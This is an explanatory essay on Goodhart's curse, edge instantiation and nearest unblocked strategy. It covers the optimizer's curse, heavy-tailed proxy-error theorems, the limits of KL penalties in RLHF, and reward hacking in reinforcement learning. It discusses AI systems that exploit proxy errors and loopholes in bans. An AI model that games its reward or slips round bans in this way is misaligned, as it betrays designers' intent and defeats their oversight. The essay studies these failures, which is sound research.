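# Goodhart's curse, edge instantiation and nearest unblocked strategy: one argument about powerful search, or three?

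## What are the three claims, and who made them?

Goodhart's curse, edge instantiation and nearest unblocked strategy are three claims about systems that choose actions by searching for the highest score, when that score only roughly matches what the designers want. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set them out in the mid-2010s in articles for Arbital, an online encyclopedia that has since closed. He uses all three to argue that AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals their makers intend, is hard and gets harder as systems become more capable.

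### Scores, searches and proxies

People often care about something they can't easily measure, so they track something else instead. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives several examples, including test scores for education and step counts for health.

Suppose someone wants to be healthier, buys a step tracker, and resolves to do whatever gives the highest daily count. The *true value*, which Yudkowsky writes as V, scores outcomes by what this person actually wants. The *proxy*, U, is the score the person optimises instead, which here is the step count. The *policy space* is the set of options the person can find and carry out, such as walking to work, swimming, or misusing the tracker.

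*Search* here means any procedure that selects high-scoring options from the policy space. It may compare options one by one, plan ahead, or repeatedly make small changes that raise the score, as the training of most current AI systems does. Yudkowsky counts this last method as search in Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* because it still selects from an enormous range of possibilities, though without listing them. A search is powerful when it selects from a very large policy space.

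If U and V are on one scale, the difference U − V is the *proxy error*. It is positive where the proxy overrates an option and negative where the proxy underrates it. With some invented figures, and with V expressed as the number of ordinary walking steps that would do the same good:

| Option | Proxy score U | True value V | Proxy error U − V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk for an hour | 6,000 | 6,000 | 0 |
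| Swim for an hour without the tracker | 0 | 8,000 | −8,000 |
| Clip the tracker to the dog's collar | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |

Swimming is the best of these by V. A search on U picks the dog.

### The claims in plain words

Goodhart's curse is the claim that choosing options by their score on a proxy, U, favours those whose scores overstate their true value, V. An option can rank first because it is good or because its score is too high, and a search that uses only U can't distinguish the two cases. Yudkowsky says that optimising the proxy "seeks out upward divergence of U from V", and he expects the effect to grow as the search covers more options.

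Edge instantiation is about what the highest-scoring option looks like. In Arbital's *Edge instantiation*, Yudkowsky claims that for most scores people might write down or teach to a machine, this option lies at an extreme of the policy space and strikes the designers as weird. If the step-counter had a workshop, the highest-scoring option might be a motor that shakes the tracker day and night, which is stranger than the dog and far from what anyone pictures on hearing "a high step count".

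The third claim comes from Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*. If someone notices the motor and forbids it, the search tends to settle on a very similar option that the ban doesn't cover, such as using a pendulum or paying a neighbour's child to do the same job. Yudkowsky's own example is a long series of bans on ways of drugging people into happiness, where each ban leaves a similar method available.

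None of this assumes a hostile machine. An early draft of the third article, preserved in the revision history on LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, explains the point with a "neutral genie" that follows the definitions in its instructions and has no other goals. The genie "neither loves you nor hates you", and it does not care what the speaker really meant unless someone has built it to. "Seeks out" is therefore a figure of speech for a by-product of ranking options by U.

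Yudkowsky also states the claims as tendencies. He calls edge instantiation a hypothesised problem and says he does not think it is unsolvable, only that it has no simple answer and that most simple fixes will fail. He concedes that nobody has yet convincingly stated the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse, which makes it hard to say which real systems the claim covers.

### Arbital and the dates

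Arbital was supposed to succeed Wikipedia. Alexei Andreev, its co-founder, recalls in *Arbital postmortem* (2018) that Yudkowsky brought him the idea around the summer of 2014 and that he at first said no. He came round: he created the site's page about itself, *Arbital* (2015), on 30 March 2015. By the summer of 2016 that page presented the site as a beta version of a home for crowdsourced explanations of mathematics. The explanations stalled because the team could not find enough people willing to write good ones, according to its own account in *What’s up with Arbital?*

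Arbital ended in 2017. LessWrong's staff later worked with MIRI to move its public pages to LessWrong. In their announcement, *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, they estimate that Yudkowsky wrote roughly a quarter of a million words of the material, mostly on subjects related to alignment.

The firmest date for any of the three articles is 12 March 2016, when Yudkowsky last edited *Edge instantiation*. Its text was therefore final within a year of Andreev's page. *Edge instantiation* already discusses nearest unblocked strategy, partly under the older name "Nearest Unblocked Neighbor", so that idea was in place by then. The article never mentions Goodhart's curse, which weakly suggests that the curse came last, even though it now reads like the general principle from which the other two follow. If it did come last, Yudkowsky described particular failures first and did not derive them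 from the general principle.

The revisions also changed the substance in places. In an earlier definition of edge instantiation, found in the page's history on LessWrong, the score "assigns" the intended outcome a high value but gives some stranger outcome a higher one. In the later version, the score only "sounds like it should assign" the intended outcome a high value. This widens the claim to include cases where designers are wrong about how their score rates the outcome they had in mind.

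These articles are working documents written as encyclopedia entries. They refer to Yudkowsky in the third person, and three headings in *Edge instantiation* still contain the note "insert probability bar", where he evidently meant to let readers record how likely they found each conclusion. The articles contain definitions, thought experiments and arguments, but report no experiments on AI systems.

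### Older ideas behind the claims

Goodhart's curse is partly named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, he observed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities (p. 308, cited in FORRT's open research glossary entry *Goodhart's Law*). She was restating Keith Hoskin, who had written a year earlier that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure (Wikipedia, *Goodhart's law*).

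Goodhart's wording differs slightly from Strathern's. He described a relation between quantities that holds until a government tries to exploit it, while her sentence is about the measure itself and applies to almost any target. Both wordings cover cases where people respond to the target, and Arbital's examples are of this kind. If a regulator requires banks to hold capital reserves of 3%, under some exact definition, accountants will rearrange balance sheets until the legal figure is a much worse guide to whether the bank is sound. IBM once paid programmers by the line of code, which encouraged them to write more lines.

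Yudkowsky formed Goodhart's curse by combining Goodhart's law with the optimizer's curse, a result in decision analysis. The optimizer's curse is that the option with the highest estimated value is, on average, overestimated, even when every estimate is unbiased. On this view, selection itself causes the problem, whether or not anybody games the measure. The long record of schools and banks bending their figures therefore supports Goodhart's law, but it is much weaker support for Goodhart's curse, because the people in those cases knew about the target and had reasons to cheat.

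Edge instantiation develops an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which uses the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where a machine satisfies its goal as worded in a way that violates what the programmers intended. Yudkowsky narrows this idea twice. He first picks out the *unforeseen maximum*, a perverse instantiation that scores higher than any option the designers thought of and is worse by their own values. Edge instantiation is the special case in which that option is at an extreme. Yudkowsky bases his explanation of why it would be there on a remark by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that maximising some aspects of a solution tends to drive the unconstrained aspects to extreme values.

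Yudkowsky credits no earlier author for nearest unblocked strategy. He compares it to how people respond to laws. When a profitable practice is banned, they very often switch to a similar one that stays just within the letter of the law.

### Two premises

Two of the articles list their assumptions. *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives three preconditions, about the kind of search, the complexity of the setting, and whether the system has an exact specification of what is valuable in that setting. *Edge instantiation* gives two broader premises.

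One premise is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal. It matters because, if intelligence brought good intentions with it, a sufficiently clever system would work out what its designers meant and do that, and the strange option at the top of the ranking would do no harm. Arbital's argument for edge instantiation relies on a stronger claim, that *most* possible utility functions (numerical scores over outcomes) give no weight to what people really meant unless someone explicitly constructs them to. Even this claim is about possible utility functions in general and doesn't settle which ones a particular training method will produce. A reader could accept orthogonality in full and still think that some methods reliably produce benign ones.

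The other premise is the complexity of value, the claim that human values have high algorithmic complexity. Roughly, this means that even the shortest program specifying them completely would be long. If human values were simple in this sense, designers could write V out in full and use it as the score, so that U = V everywhere. The top-scoring option might still be extreme, but it would also be the option the designers most wanted, with every drawback already counted. On Yudkowsky's account, then, an extreme option is harmful only if U and V differ, and he expects them to differ because human values are complex.

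Yudkowsky illustrates the premise in *Nearest unblocked strategy* with the word "poisonous". It is one simple idea to a person, but the set of poisonous molecules has a hopelessly irregular boundary within the space of all possible molecules. The boundary of "low-value" is even more irregular, because the term has to cover everything that people care about. Yudkowsky concludes that an instruction like "do X, but not in some weird, worthless way" only looks short, and that neither a handful of bans nor a set of human-labelled examples is likely to convey what it means. The point about bans follows fairly directly from the premise. The point about examples needs a further assumption about how well a machine can generalise from them, which experiments can help test.

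Goodhart's curse seems to require only some error in the proxy, which could come from complex values or from ordinary measurement noise. A judge who glances at each of a thousand photographs and picks the best will tend to overrate the winner, even if the judge's taste is simple. If so, at least one of the three claims could survive the loss of a premise that another depends on.

### One cause or several?

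The literature gives conflicting hints about how many claims there are. Arbital treats them as intertwined because, once one perverse option is forbidden, the new maximum is likely to be at another extreme, so the failure of bans looks like edge instantiation happening again. *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, a forum post that its writer has since replaced with an updated version, lists edge instantiation as one of many concepts close to Goodhart's curse and splits the curse into three mechanisms. By that count, there may be more than three claims, or the names may not match the real divisions.

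The three claims may share one cause, or each may be able to hold or fail alone. If they share a cause, an experiment that confirms one claim is evidence for the others, and removing that cause should fix all three problems. If they have different causes, each claim needs its own evidence, and a designer who fixes one problem may still face the others.

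## Why does picking the highest score favour overestimates?

The reasoning behind Goodhart's curse started with auctions. Suppose several people bid for an item worth exactly $10 to each of them. None of them knows this, so each bids their own estimate. The estimates are unbiased, which here means that each bidder is as likely to go $2 too high as $2 too low. But the highest bid wins, and it probably comes from someone who went too high. This is Arbital's version of the winner's curse. Bidders could protect themselves by bidding less than their estimates, but in laboratory auctions they tend not to. Experimental economists including Levin count the resulting losses among the most robust findings about auctions of this type.

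### The optimizer's curse

The same thing happens to one person choosing among several options. Smith and Winkler (2006) worked this out in *The Optimizer's Curse* for decision analysis, the field that helps organisations compare investments and plans. The observation is older. Their paper cites a 1971 article on competitive bidding from a petroleum journal and a 1974 note on the apparent bias of revenue estimates for investment projects.

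Suppose an analyst produces an estimate U of each option's true value V, and a client picks the option with the highest U. In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, three options are all worth exactly 0. Each estimate has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, but the chosen option is worth 0, so the client is disappointed by 0.85 on average. The average disappointment rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

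Ben-Haim's notes also contain a proof that takes one line. Let a be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then

U(a) − V(a) ≥ U(a) − V(b) ≥ U(b) − V(b).

The left inequality holds because b is worth at least as much as a, and the right one because a's estimate is at least as high as b's. The estimate of b is unbiased, so the quantity on the far right averages zero. The overestimate of the chosen option, on the far left, therefore averages zero or more. It averages exactly zero only if the client always chooses b.

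The size of the effect depends on how different the options are and on whether their errors are correlated. Smith and Winkler (2006) simulated three options with evenly spaced true values. A mistake in the simulation made their published figures wrong, so the figures here come from their correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007). When the options are one standard deviation of noise apart, the client picks the best one 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 originally reported. At two standard deviations, the client picks the best one 92% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.21, not 0.05. Disappointment therefore shrinks more slowly than the 2006 paper suggested as the options get further apart.

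Shared errors also weaken the effect. Several strategies for developing a product may all depend on the same guess about whether the technology will work. If that guess is too optimistic, every estimate is too high, and picking the highest adds no further overestimate. Yudkowsky lists similar conditions under which someone could reason safely about a large policy space: very precise estimates, mostly correlated errors, a best option whose lead exceeds the uncertainty, and good prior knowledge combined with known noise levels.

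### When some estimates are much noisier than others

In the three-option example, the client is disappointed but loses nothing by choosing the option with the highest estimate, since all the options are equally good. In an example on Arbital, the choice itself goes wrong. Five actions are each worth 10, and their estimates have noise with a standard deviation of 2. Another five are each worth −20, and their estimates have noise with a standard deviation of 100. Yudkowsky says only that a bad action is likely to have the highest estimate.

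The arithmetic supports his claim. The best of the five good actions has an estimate of about 12.3 on average. To beat this, a bad action needs noise above about 32, or a third of a standard deviation, and each has a 37% chance of that. The chance that all five fall short is less than 10%, so a bad action wins about nine times in ten. The chosen action's estimate averages about 99, but its true value averages about −17.

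Each estimate is still unbiased here. The bad actions get chosen because the analyst knows so little about them that their estimates are extreme in both directions, and picking the highest score selects only from the high extremes.

### The Bayesian correction and Yudkowsky's reply

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about an option's value and not as the value itself. The analyst first writes down a prior, which is a probability distribution for the true values before any estimate comes in, and states how noisy each estimate is. Bayes' rule then turns each estimate into a revised one. If the prior is normal with mean m and variance s², and the noise is normal with variance σ², the revised estimate is

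m + (U − m) × s² / (s² + σ²).

The fraction is close to 1 when the noise is small compared with the spread of true values, and close to 0 when the noise is comparatively large. With a prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 20 for the ten actions, an estimate of 12 for a good action hardly changes, while an estimate of 100 for a bad one shrinks to about 4. If the client ranks the actions by the revised estimates, a bad action comes first less than 1% of the time.

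Smith and Winkler call the key issue "proper conditioning", in a passage that a reader quotes in a comment on the LessWrong essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The original estimates are right on average for a given true value, but the client knows only the estimates when choosing. The revised figures are right on average for a given set of estimates, so they stay right on average when the client uses those estimates to choose.

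The correction doesn't always change the decision. When the analyst has the same prior for every option and every estimate has the same amount of noise, all the figures shrink by the same fraction and the ranking stays the same. The client picks the same option but expects less from it.

Yudkowsky replies that the remedy assumes a perfect prior and perfect knowledge of the noise. If either contains a large flaw, he expects a search over a very wide space to find it. The ten actions illustrate the problem. Suppose the analyst keeps the same prior but underestimates the noise in the five bad estimates, which has a real standard deviation of 100. With a guess of 80, one of those five actions wins about 6% of the time. With a guess of 50, one wins about half the time, and with a guess of 10, one wins 89% of the time, almost as often as with no correction.

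Ben-Haim similarly asks where the probabilities are supposed to come from, and a reader of the LessWrong essay worries that the revised figures may only mask old mistakes. One answer is to estimate the prior from the whole group of options, using a hierarchical model. Smith and Winkler do this, as does an article from the following year that its co-author recalls in the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026). This works only if the group is informative about its members. In *Reversing the Stein Effect*, Perlman and Chaudhuri (2012) warn that a statistician who shrinks data towards a point chosen from those same data, without reliable knowledge of the true value, will probably do worse than one who doesn't shrink them.

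So Yudkowsky is right that the correction gives no guarantee, but an imperfect prior can still help. In his example, a guess of 80 removes most of the damage. How much protection is left depends on how large the prior's flaws are and how many options they affect.

### A larger search can still find better options

Selecting by U can work much better than it does with the ten actions. Suppose each option's V and proxy error, X, are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, with U = V + X. Someone draws many options and takes the one with the highest U.

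| Options searched | Average U of the winner | Average V of the winner | Average V if the searcher could see V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

Half of the winner's score is error, because V and X contribute equally to the variation in U. The overestimate therefore grows with the size of the search, as Goodhart's curse predicts, but the winner's V grows at the same rate. The searcher gets about 70% of the V that a search on V itself would have found, and no policy based only on U does better than taking the highest score.

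Arbital credits this point to the MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant, and it is one reason why Yudkowsky leaves the exact conditions for the curse open. It also shows that harder selection can find larger errors and still lead to better outcomes, as it does in the table.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied the correlation between U and V among only the top-scoring options. With normal distributions, this correlation falls towards zero as the selection gets stricter, though extremely slowly. The score becomes a poor guide to which of these options is best, but as a group they keep improving. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this outcome benign.

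They also drop the assumption that V and X are independent. If the two are jointly normal, the average V of options scoring above a high threshold t is approximately

t × (Var(V) + Cov(V, X)) / Var(U).

The numerator is the covariance of U and V. So if the proxy starts out positively correlated with true value, V keeps rising as selection gets harder. For harder selection to stop helping, the errors must depart in some way from a normal distribution.

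### Errors with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) states the missing conditions in terms of the tail of the error, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Power laws are heavy-tailed, unlike normal distributions.

A very high score U = V + X probably comes from both V and X if the error X is light-tailed, and probably from X alone if it is heavy-tailed. Heights are light-tailed, so if two people picked at random have a combined height of 4.2 metres, both are probably tall. Fortunes are heavy-tailed, so if two people picked at random have a combined fortune of ten billion dollars, one is probably a billionaire and the other probably has ordinary wealth.

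The effect on selection can be seen by comparing an option with V = 1 to one with V = 0. To reach a threshold t, the first needs an error of at least t − 1 and the second an error of at least t. How strongly selection favours the better option depends on how much more likely the smaller error is.

| Distribution of the error | Advantage of V = 1 at t = 5 | At t = 10 | As t grows |
|---|---|---|---|
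| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 110 times | about 15,000 times | grows without limit |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7 times | stays the same |
| Power law, P(X > t) = 1/t³ | 2.0 times | 1.4 times | falls to 1 |

With normal errors, a stricter threshold favours good options more and more. With power-law errors it eventually stops favouring them at all.

Two theorems in *Catastrophic Goodhart* make this precise. Both assume that V and X are independent and that V has a finite average. One covers light tails, where the probability that X exceeds t + 1 becomes negligible compared with the probability that it exceeds t as t grows. If V also has no upper limit, the average V of options scoring above t grows without limit as t does. The proof follows the reasoning in the top row of the table. The advantage of any better option over any worse one keeps growing, so the selected options have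 ever higher V.

The other theorem covers heavy tails. It requires X to be subexponential, which is slightly stricter than heavy-tailed, and V to have a distinctly thinner tail than X. As t rises, the average V of options scoring above t then returns to the average V of all options. For ordinary values of V the advantage is close to 1, so selecting on U barely changes their distribution. The rest of the proof shows that the exceptional cases, where V is hugely negative, V reaches the threshold almost by itself, or V and X are both moderately large, become too rare to matter.

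"Catastrophic" is a strong word for this result, because the searcher ends up no better or worse off than someone who picked an option at random. The loss is relative to what a less strict selection would have achieved.

The exponential distribution lies on the boundary between the two theorems. El-Mhamdi and Hoang pair an exponentially distributed error with a V that is uniform between 0 and 1, and find that stronger selection raises V at first and then has no further effect on it. If the error averages a tenth of the range of V, V levels off at about 0.9.

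When they keep V between 0 and 1 but give the error a power law, stricter selection makes the average V rise, then fall sharply, and finally return to its value without selection. Along the way, U and V become negatively correlated among the top options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang explain this by a property of power laws: among errors that exceed some amount, the average excess is proportional to that amount. An option with low V needs a larger error to reach the threshold, so it tends to overshoot by more when it gets there. With a density that falls as the power 3.5, options with V = 0 that clear a threshold of 10 score 16.7 on average, while those with V = 1 score 16.0. Picking the highest scores among them therefore yields slightly worse options.

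They also suggest roughly where the decline begins. If the correlation between U and V is 0.9 across all options, selecting more strictly than the top 49% may already be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. These limits don't hold for every heavy tail. When the paper gives both V and X power laws, the same rule would put the turning point at the best 1 in 256, but the calculated point is about 1 in 4 million. When the tail of V is thicker than the tail of the error, there is no decline, and the correlation among top options goes to 1.

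### Why staying close to a trusted system may not help

Kwa and colleagues were mainly interested in a safeguard used in training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict people's ratings, then adjust the language model so that its outputs score highly. They usually subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, to keep the language model from drifting far from the original. They hope that if it stays close, its outputs will be ones the reward model scores accurately.

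The paper proves that this hope can fail with heavy-tailed rewards. For any average score and any nonzero divergence, however small, some policy reaches that score within that divergence. The proof shifts a little probability onto outputs with enormous scores. Suppose the chance that the original model produces an output scoring above t is 1/t³. If the new model produces an output scoring above a million once in every 100,000 attempts, its average score rises by about 10. The divergence is only about 0.0003, because the two models behave alike almost all the time. If the enormous scores come from error, V barely changes. With light tails, making extreme outputs more frequent adds too much divergence for this to work, so a small divergence allows only a small rise in the average score.

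The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the score and the divergence would grow, in which case V could still improve. They also note that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the problem, and the reward models they tested appeared to be light-tailed.

### When the error depends on the true value

The reassuring theorem about light tails needs V and X to be independent, and there is no general reason to expect that. A footnote in *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives a simple example where the result fails. V is standard normal. Options with V between −1 and 1 have normal errors with variance 4, and all other options have no error. The proxy is unbiased for every value of V and has no heavy tails, but harder selection favours mediocre options with large errors. An excellent option has no error, so it can reach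 a high score only if V itself is that high, which is much rarer.

Kwa and colleagues say the average V in this example approaches 0. It actually approaches 1, because within the noisy band a higher V still makes the threshold easier to reach. Their conclusion still holds, because the average V stops growing, whereas it would rise forever in the independent case.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of V, but has a thicker tail the lower V is. The highest scores then come from the worst options. As selection becomes stricter, the average V falls without limit, which does not happen when the error is heavy-tailed but independent of V.

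Majka and El-Mhamdi add a counterexample to the rule that thicker-tailed errors are worse. In it, V is always positive and follows an exponential distribution, and the options with the smallest V have the largest errors. As the threshold rises, the average V falls towards zero. It falls faster when the error has a thinner tail, because large errors are then more tightly linked to small V.

These examples are constructed, so they prove that certain combinations are possible but don't show how often real proxies have them. They do establish that neither an unbiased proxy nor a constant error variance is enough to make hard selection safe. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence matters in practice, because the reward models they examined had light tails, yet researchers have seen true performance fall in language-model training.

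### Noise and mistakes in the definition

The word "error" has covered two different things so far. In Smith and Winkler's work, it means noise. The analyst knows what to measure but measures it imperfectly, so another study would give a different answer. Yudkowsky is mostly concerned with a proxy that measures the wrong thing in the same way every time.

Yudkowsky separates the two by adding a third quantity, T, between U and V. T is the target that the designers formally specified, U is the system's current estimate of T, and V is still what the designers actually want. In the step-counter example from the previous section, U is the tracker's reading, T is the number of steps actually taken, and V is health. A better tracker brings U closer to T but doesn't narrow the gap between T and V, so someone who paces on an injured knee until midnight will still get a high score. Yudkowsky therefore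 expects errors in estimating T to shrink as a system learns more, while errors in defining T remain. He uses this to question proposals for systems that stay uncertain about their goal.

The optimizer's curse is a theorem about noise. It averages over all the estimates an analyst might have produced, but a fixed definition has no such variation. To apply the formulas to a definition, one has to treat the options themselves as random draws, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang do, and ask how often the definition overrates a randomly drawn option. Whether the errors are unbiased, heavy-tailed or independent of V then depends on the particular definition and policy space.

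One result carries over with no assumptions about probability. Let a be the option with the highest U and b the one with the highest V. Since U(a) is at least U(b), rearranging gives

V(b) − V(a) ≤ (proxy error at a) − (proxy error at b).

The loss from using the proxy is therefore never larger than the difference between these two errors. If U is within 1 point of V for every option, the searcher loses at most 2 points, even in an infinite policy space. Mistakes that are small for every option can cause only a small loss. Yudkowsky's claim that enormous optimisation pressure will make "little tiny mistakes" break a system can only be right if "tiny" means that the mistakes affect few options.

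In this invented example of a rare but large mistake, V is standard normal and the proxy equals V, except that a loophole adds 20 points to one option in a thousand. In the middle column of the table, the options in the loophole are otherwise ordinary. In the right-hand column, they are worth 5 points less than the rest on average.

| Options searched | Average V of the winner, ordinary loophole | Average V of the winner, bad loophole |
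|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | −1.8 |
| 10,000 | 1.5 | −3.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.2 | −1.8 |

A small search rarely finds an option in the loophole. A search of a thousand options probably finds one and picks it however good or bad it is, so V drops. A much larger search finds many such options and can pick a good one, so V recovers. If the options in the loophole are bad to start with, V recovers from a much lower level. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a similar fall and recovery in numerical calculations with log-normal errors, though they caution that the numbers may not be reliable.

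El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a mistake of definition in a setting closer to a real product. A recommendation algorithm suggests content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. In the test used to choose the algorithm, these tastes drift slowly, but the actual user's tastes drift much faster. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the test score and the real result have a correlation of 0.8, which most people would consider a good proxy. Yet the algorithm with the highest test score gets only 986 on the real measure, where the best algorithm gets 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that such a simple model is not compelling evidence about practice. It does show that one wrong assumption in a fixed test can produce the damaging pattern without any measurement noise.

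### Is harm the default?

Maier, Maier and David (2025) go further in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, claiming that the harmful regime is a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI under continued optimisation. In that regime, the goal and the proxy become negatively correlated, and further optimisation reduces V.

Their argument starts from the fact that training never satisfies its objective perfectly. A model can represent only some functions, it learns from a finite sample, and the training procedure stops short of the optimum. The objective is itself a proxy, because nobody can write human preferences out in full. Some discrepancy between what developers want and what they get is therefore certain. Maier and colleagues conclude from the theorems of El-Mhamdi and his co-authors that the outcome depends mainly on whether this discrepancy has a thicker tail than the goal. Nobody can measure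 that tail, because nobody can write down the goal. But they think the discrepancy is unlikely to have the thinner tail, because the proxy leaves so many aspects of the outcome unconstrained that the discrepancy has many ways to grow.

The early steps of the argument are sound, but the later ones are weaker. If nobody can measure the tail, nobody knows whether it is thick, so there is no more reason to expect the harmful outcome than the benign one. The paper's abstract makes the more careful claim that, without a mathematical description of the discrepancy, developers can't distinguish it from the kind that collapses. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show how likely collapse is.

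The error's tail doesn't have to be thinner than V's, either. If V has a variance of 1 and the error has an independent normal distribution with a variance of 4, the error has the thicker tail, but V still rises on average by a fifth of any increase in U. When V and the error depend on each other, the thickness of the tail may not be what matters most, as Majka and El-Mhamdi's example showed.

The remark about unconstrained aspects matters most, but it could support either light or heavy tails. If many small independent mistakes add up, their sum tends towards a normal distribution, which is the benign case. If mistakes multiply, or if a single one can grow until it outweighs the rest, the result is a heavy tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang expect heavy tails in some settings because systems that change the environment they operate in create feedback loops, which are a known source of power laws.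 A recommendation system that shapes its users' tastes fits that description better than a program that sorts photographs.

Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover only specific families of distributions. The theorems also all describe limits, whereas a real system searches a finite set of options, so its scores are finite and may be far from the limit. In the power-law example above, the turning point was at 1 option in 4 million. A large training run can easily be that selective, but a committee comparing job applicants can't.

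Their practical recommendation is to limit optimisation, either by stopping training early or by restricting what the model can represent. The case for this requires only a real chance of harm, even if harm isn't the default, a turning point that nobody can locate beforehand, and losses beyond that point that are large compared with the gains from going on. The theorems support the first two conditions. The third depends on what the overrated options are like, which a formula that treats V and the error as random numbers can't describe.

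## Why would the highest-scoring option be extreme and unforeseen?

Edge instantiation draws on a remark in *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment that Stuart Russell (2014) posted on the website Edge in response to Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI*. Russell says that a system optimising a function of n variables, when the objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result. He adds that this is essentially the old story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

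### A budget with two goods

The forum post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* remarks that Russell's claim is not immediately obvious. The claim does need an extra condition, which is that changing an omitted variable frees something the system can use to raise the score, such as money, time or space. Otherwise the system has no reason to change it.

Suppose two goods, a and b, share a budget of 10 units. The true value V is √(ab), so each good is worthless without the other. The proxy U counts only a. At the start, 2 units go to each good and 6 are unused. The last column shows a different true value, √a + √b, under which each good is worth something by itself.

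| Stage | a | b | U | V = √(ab) | V = √a + √b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Unused units go to a | 8 | 2 | 8 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| One unit moves from b to a | 9 | 1 | 9 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Everything goes to a | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| Best split for V | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 4.5 |

While there are unused units, raising U also raises V, and an observer would think the proxy was working well. Once they run out, the only way to get more a is to give up b. The last two units of a raise U by a quarter and, in the first version, reduce V to zero.

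In the second version, b also ends at zero, but the damage is much smaller. V falls from 4.2 to 3.2, still above its starting value of 2.8. Russell's observation explains why an omitted good disappears, but the harm depends on whether the other goods can make up for it.

### Why linear scores end at corners

Leaving b out of the score is the simplest way to lose b, but including it may not be enough. Suppose the proxy is U = 1.01a + b, which weights the two goods almost equally. Exchanging a unit of b for a unit of a raises U by 0.01, however much b is left. U is therefore highest when all of b has been exchanged, which makes V = √(ab) zero.

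The highest-scoring option is extreme whenever the score and the constraints are both linear, meaning that each extra unit of a good adds the same amount to the score and uses the same amount of the budget. The allowed options then form a shape with flat sides. From any point inside it, some direction raises the score, so the search continues until it reaches a side. It then moves along that side to a corner, unless every point on the side has the same score, in which case the whole side is optimal, including its corners.

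The proxy U = 2√a + √b has diminishing returns. It gives a twice the weight of b, a much larger error than in the linear proxy, yet its maximum is at a = 8 and b = 2, where V is 4 out of a possible 5. The maximum keeps some b because each unit of b adds more to U when b is scarce. In this example, the shape of the proxy matters more than getting the weights right.

### The same picture in reinforcement learning

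Karwowski, Bai and colleagues apply this geometry to systems that learn from numerical rewards in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They assume a finite number of situations and actions, and describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, giving less weight to later steps. The possible lists of frequencies form a flat-sided shape whose corners are policies that always take the same action in the same situation. The expected total reward is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so it is linear, and some corner always maximises it.

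The true reward and the proxy each point in some direction within this shape. Training on the proxy roughly follows the proxy's steepest upward path. If the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees, the true reward also rises at first. When the path reaches a side of the shape, it has to turn and follow that side, and the true reward may start to fall.

In the budget example, optimizing a proxy that counts only a moves the solution from (2, 2) straight to (8, 2), then along the budget line to (10, 0). If the true reward is a + 2b, it rises from 6 to 12 and then falls to 10. If it is 2a + b, it rises from 6 to 18 and then to 20. According to Karwowski and colleagues, the true reward can fall only if the angle between it and the proxy is larger than the angle between the proxy and a line perpendicular to the side, which here is the budget line. The angle between the proxy and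 that perpendicular is 45 degrees. The angle between the true reward and the proxy is 63 degrees for a + 2b and 27 degrees for 2a + b.

As training continues, the path meets more sides and gains less proxy reward per step, which makes a fall in true reward more likely. To measure how often this happens, Karwowski and colleagues trained policies in small artificial environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated problems. They drew the true reward at random and made proxies by mixing that reward with a second random one. In 19.3% of about 30,000 cases, the true reward rose and then fell. They call this common, though most cases showed no such drop, and the percentage depends on how they generated the problems.

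They also derive a rule that stops training when the proxy gain per unit of change in the policy, divided by the steepest possible gain, drops below the sine of the largest angle that the true reward might make with the proxy. On the budget line the gain is 0.71. With an angle of 63 degrees (sine 0.89), the rule stops training at (8, 2), and with an angle of 27 degrees (sine 0.45), training continues. The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it guards against the worst true reward that the angle allows. Using the rule also requires knowing how wrong the proxy might be.

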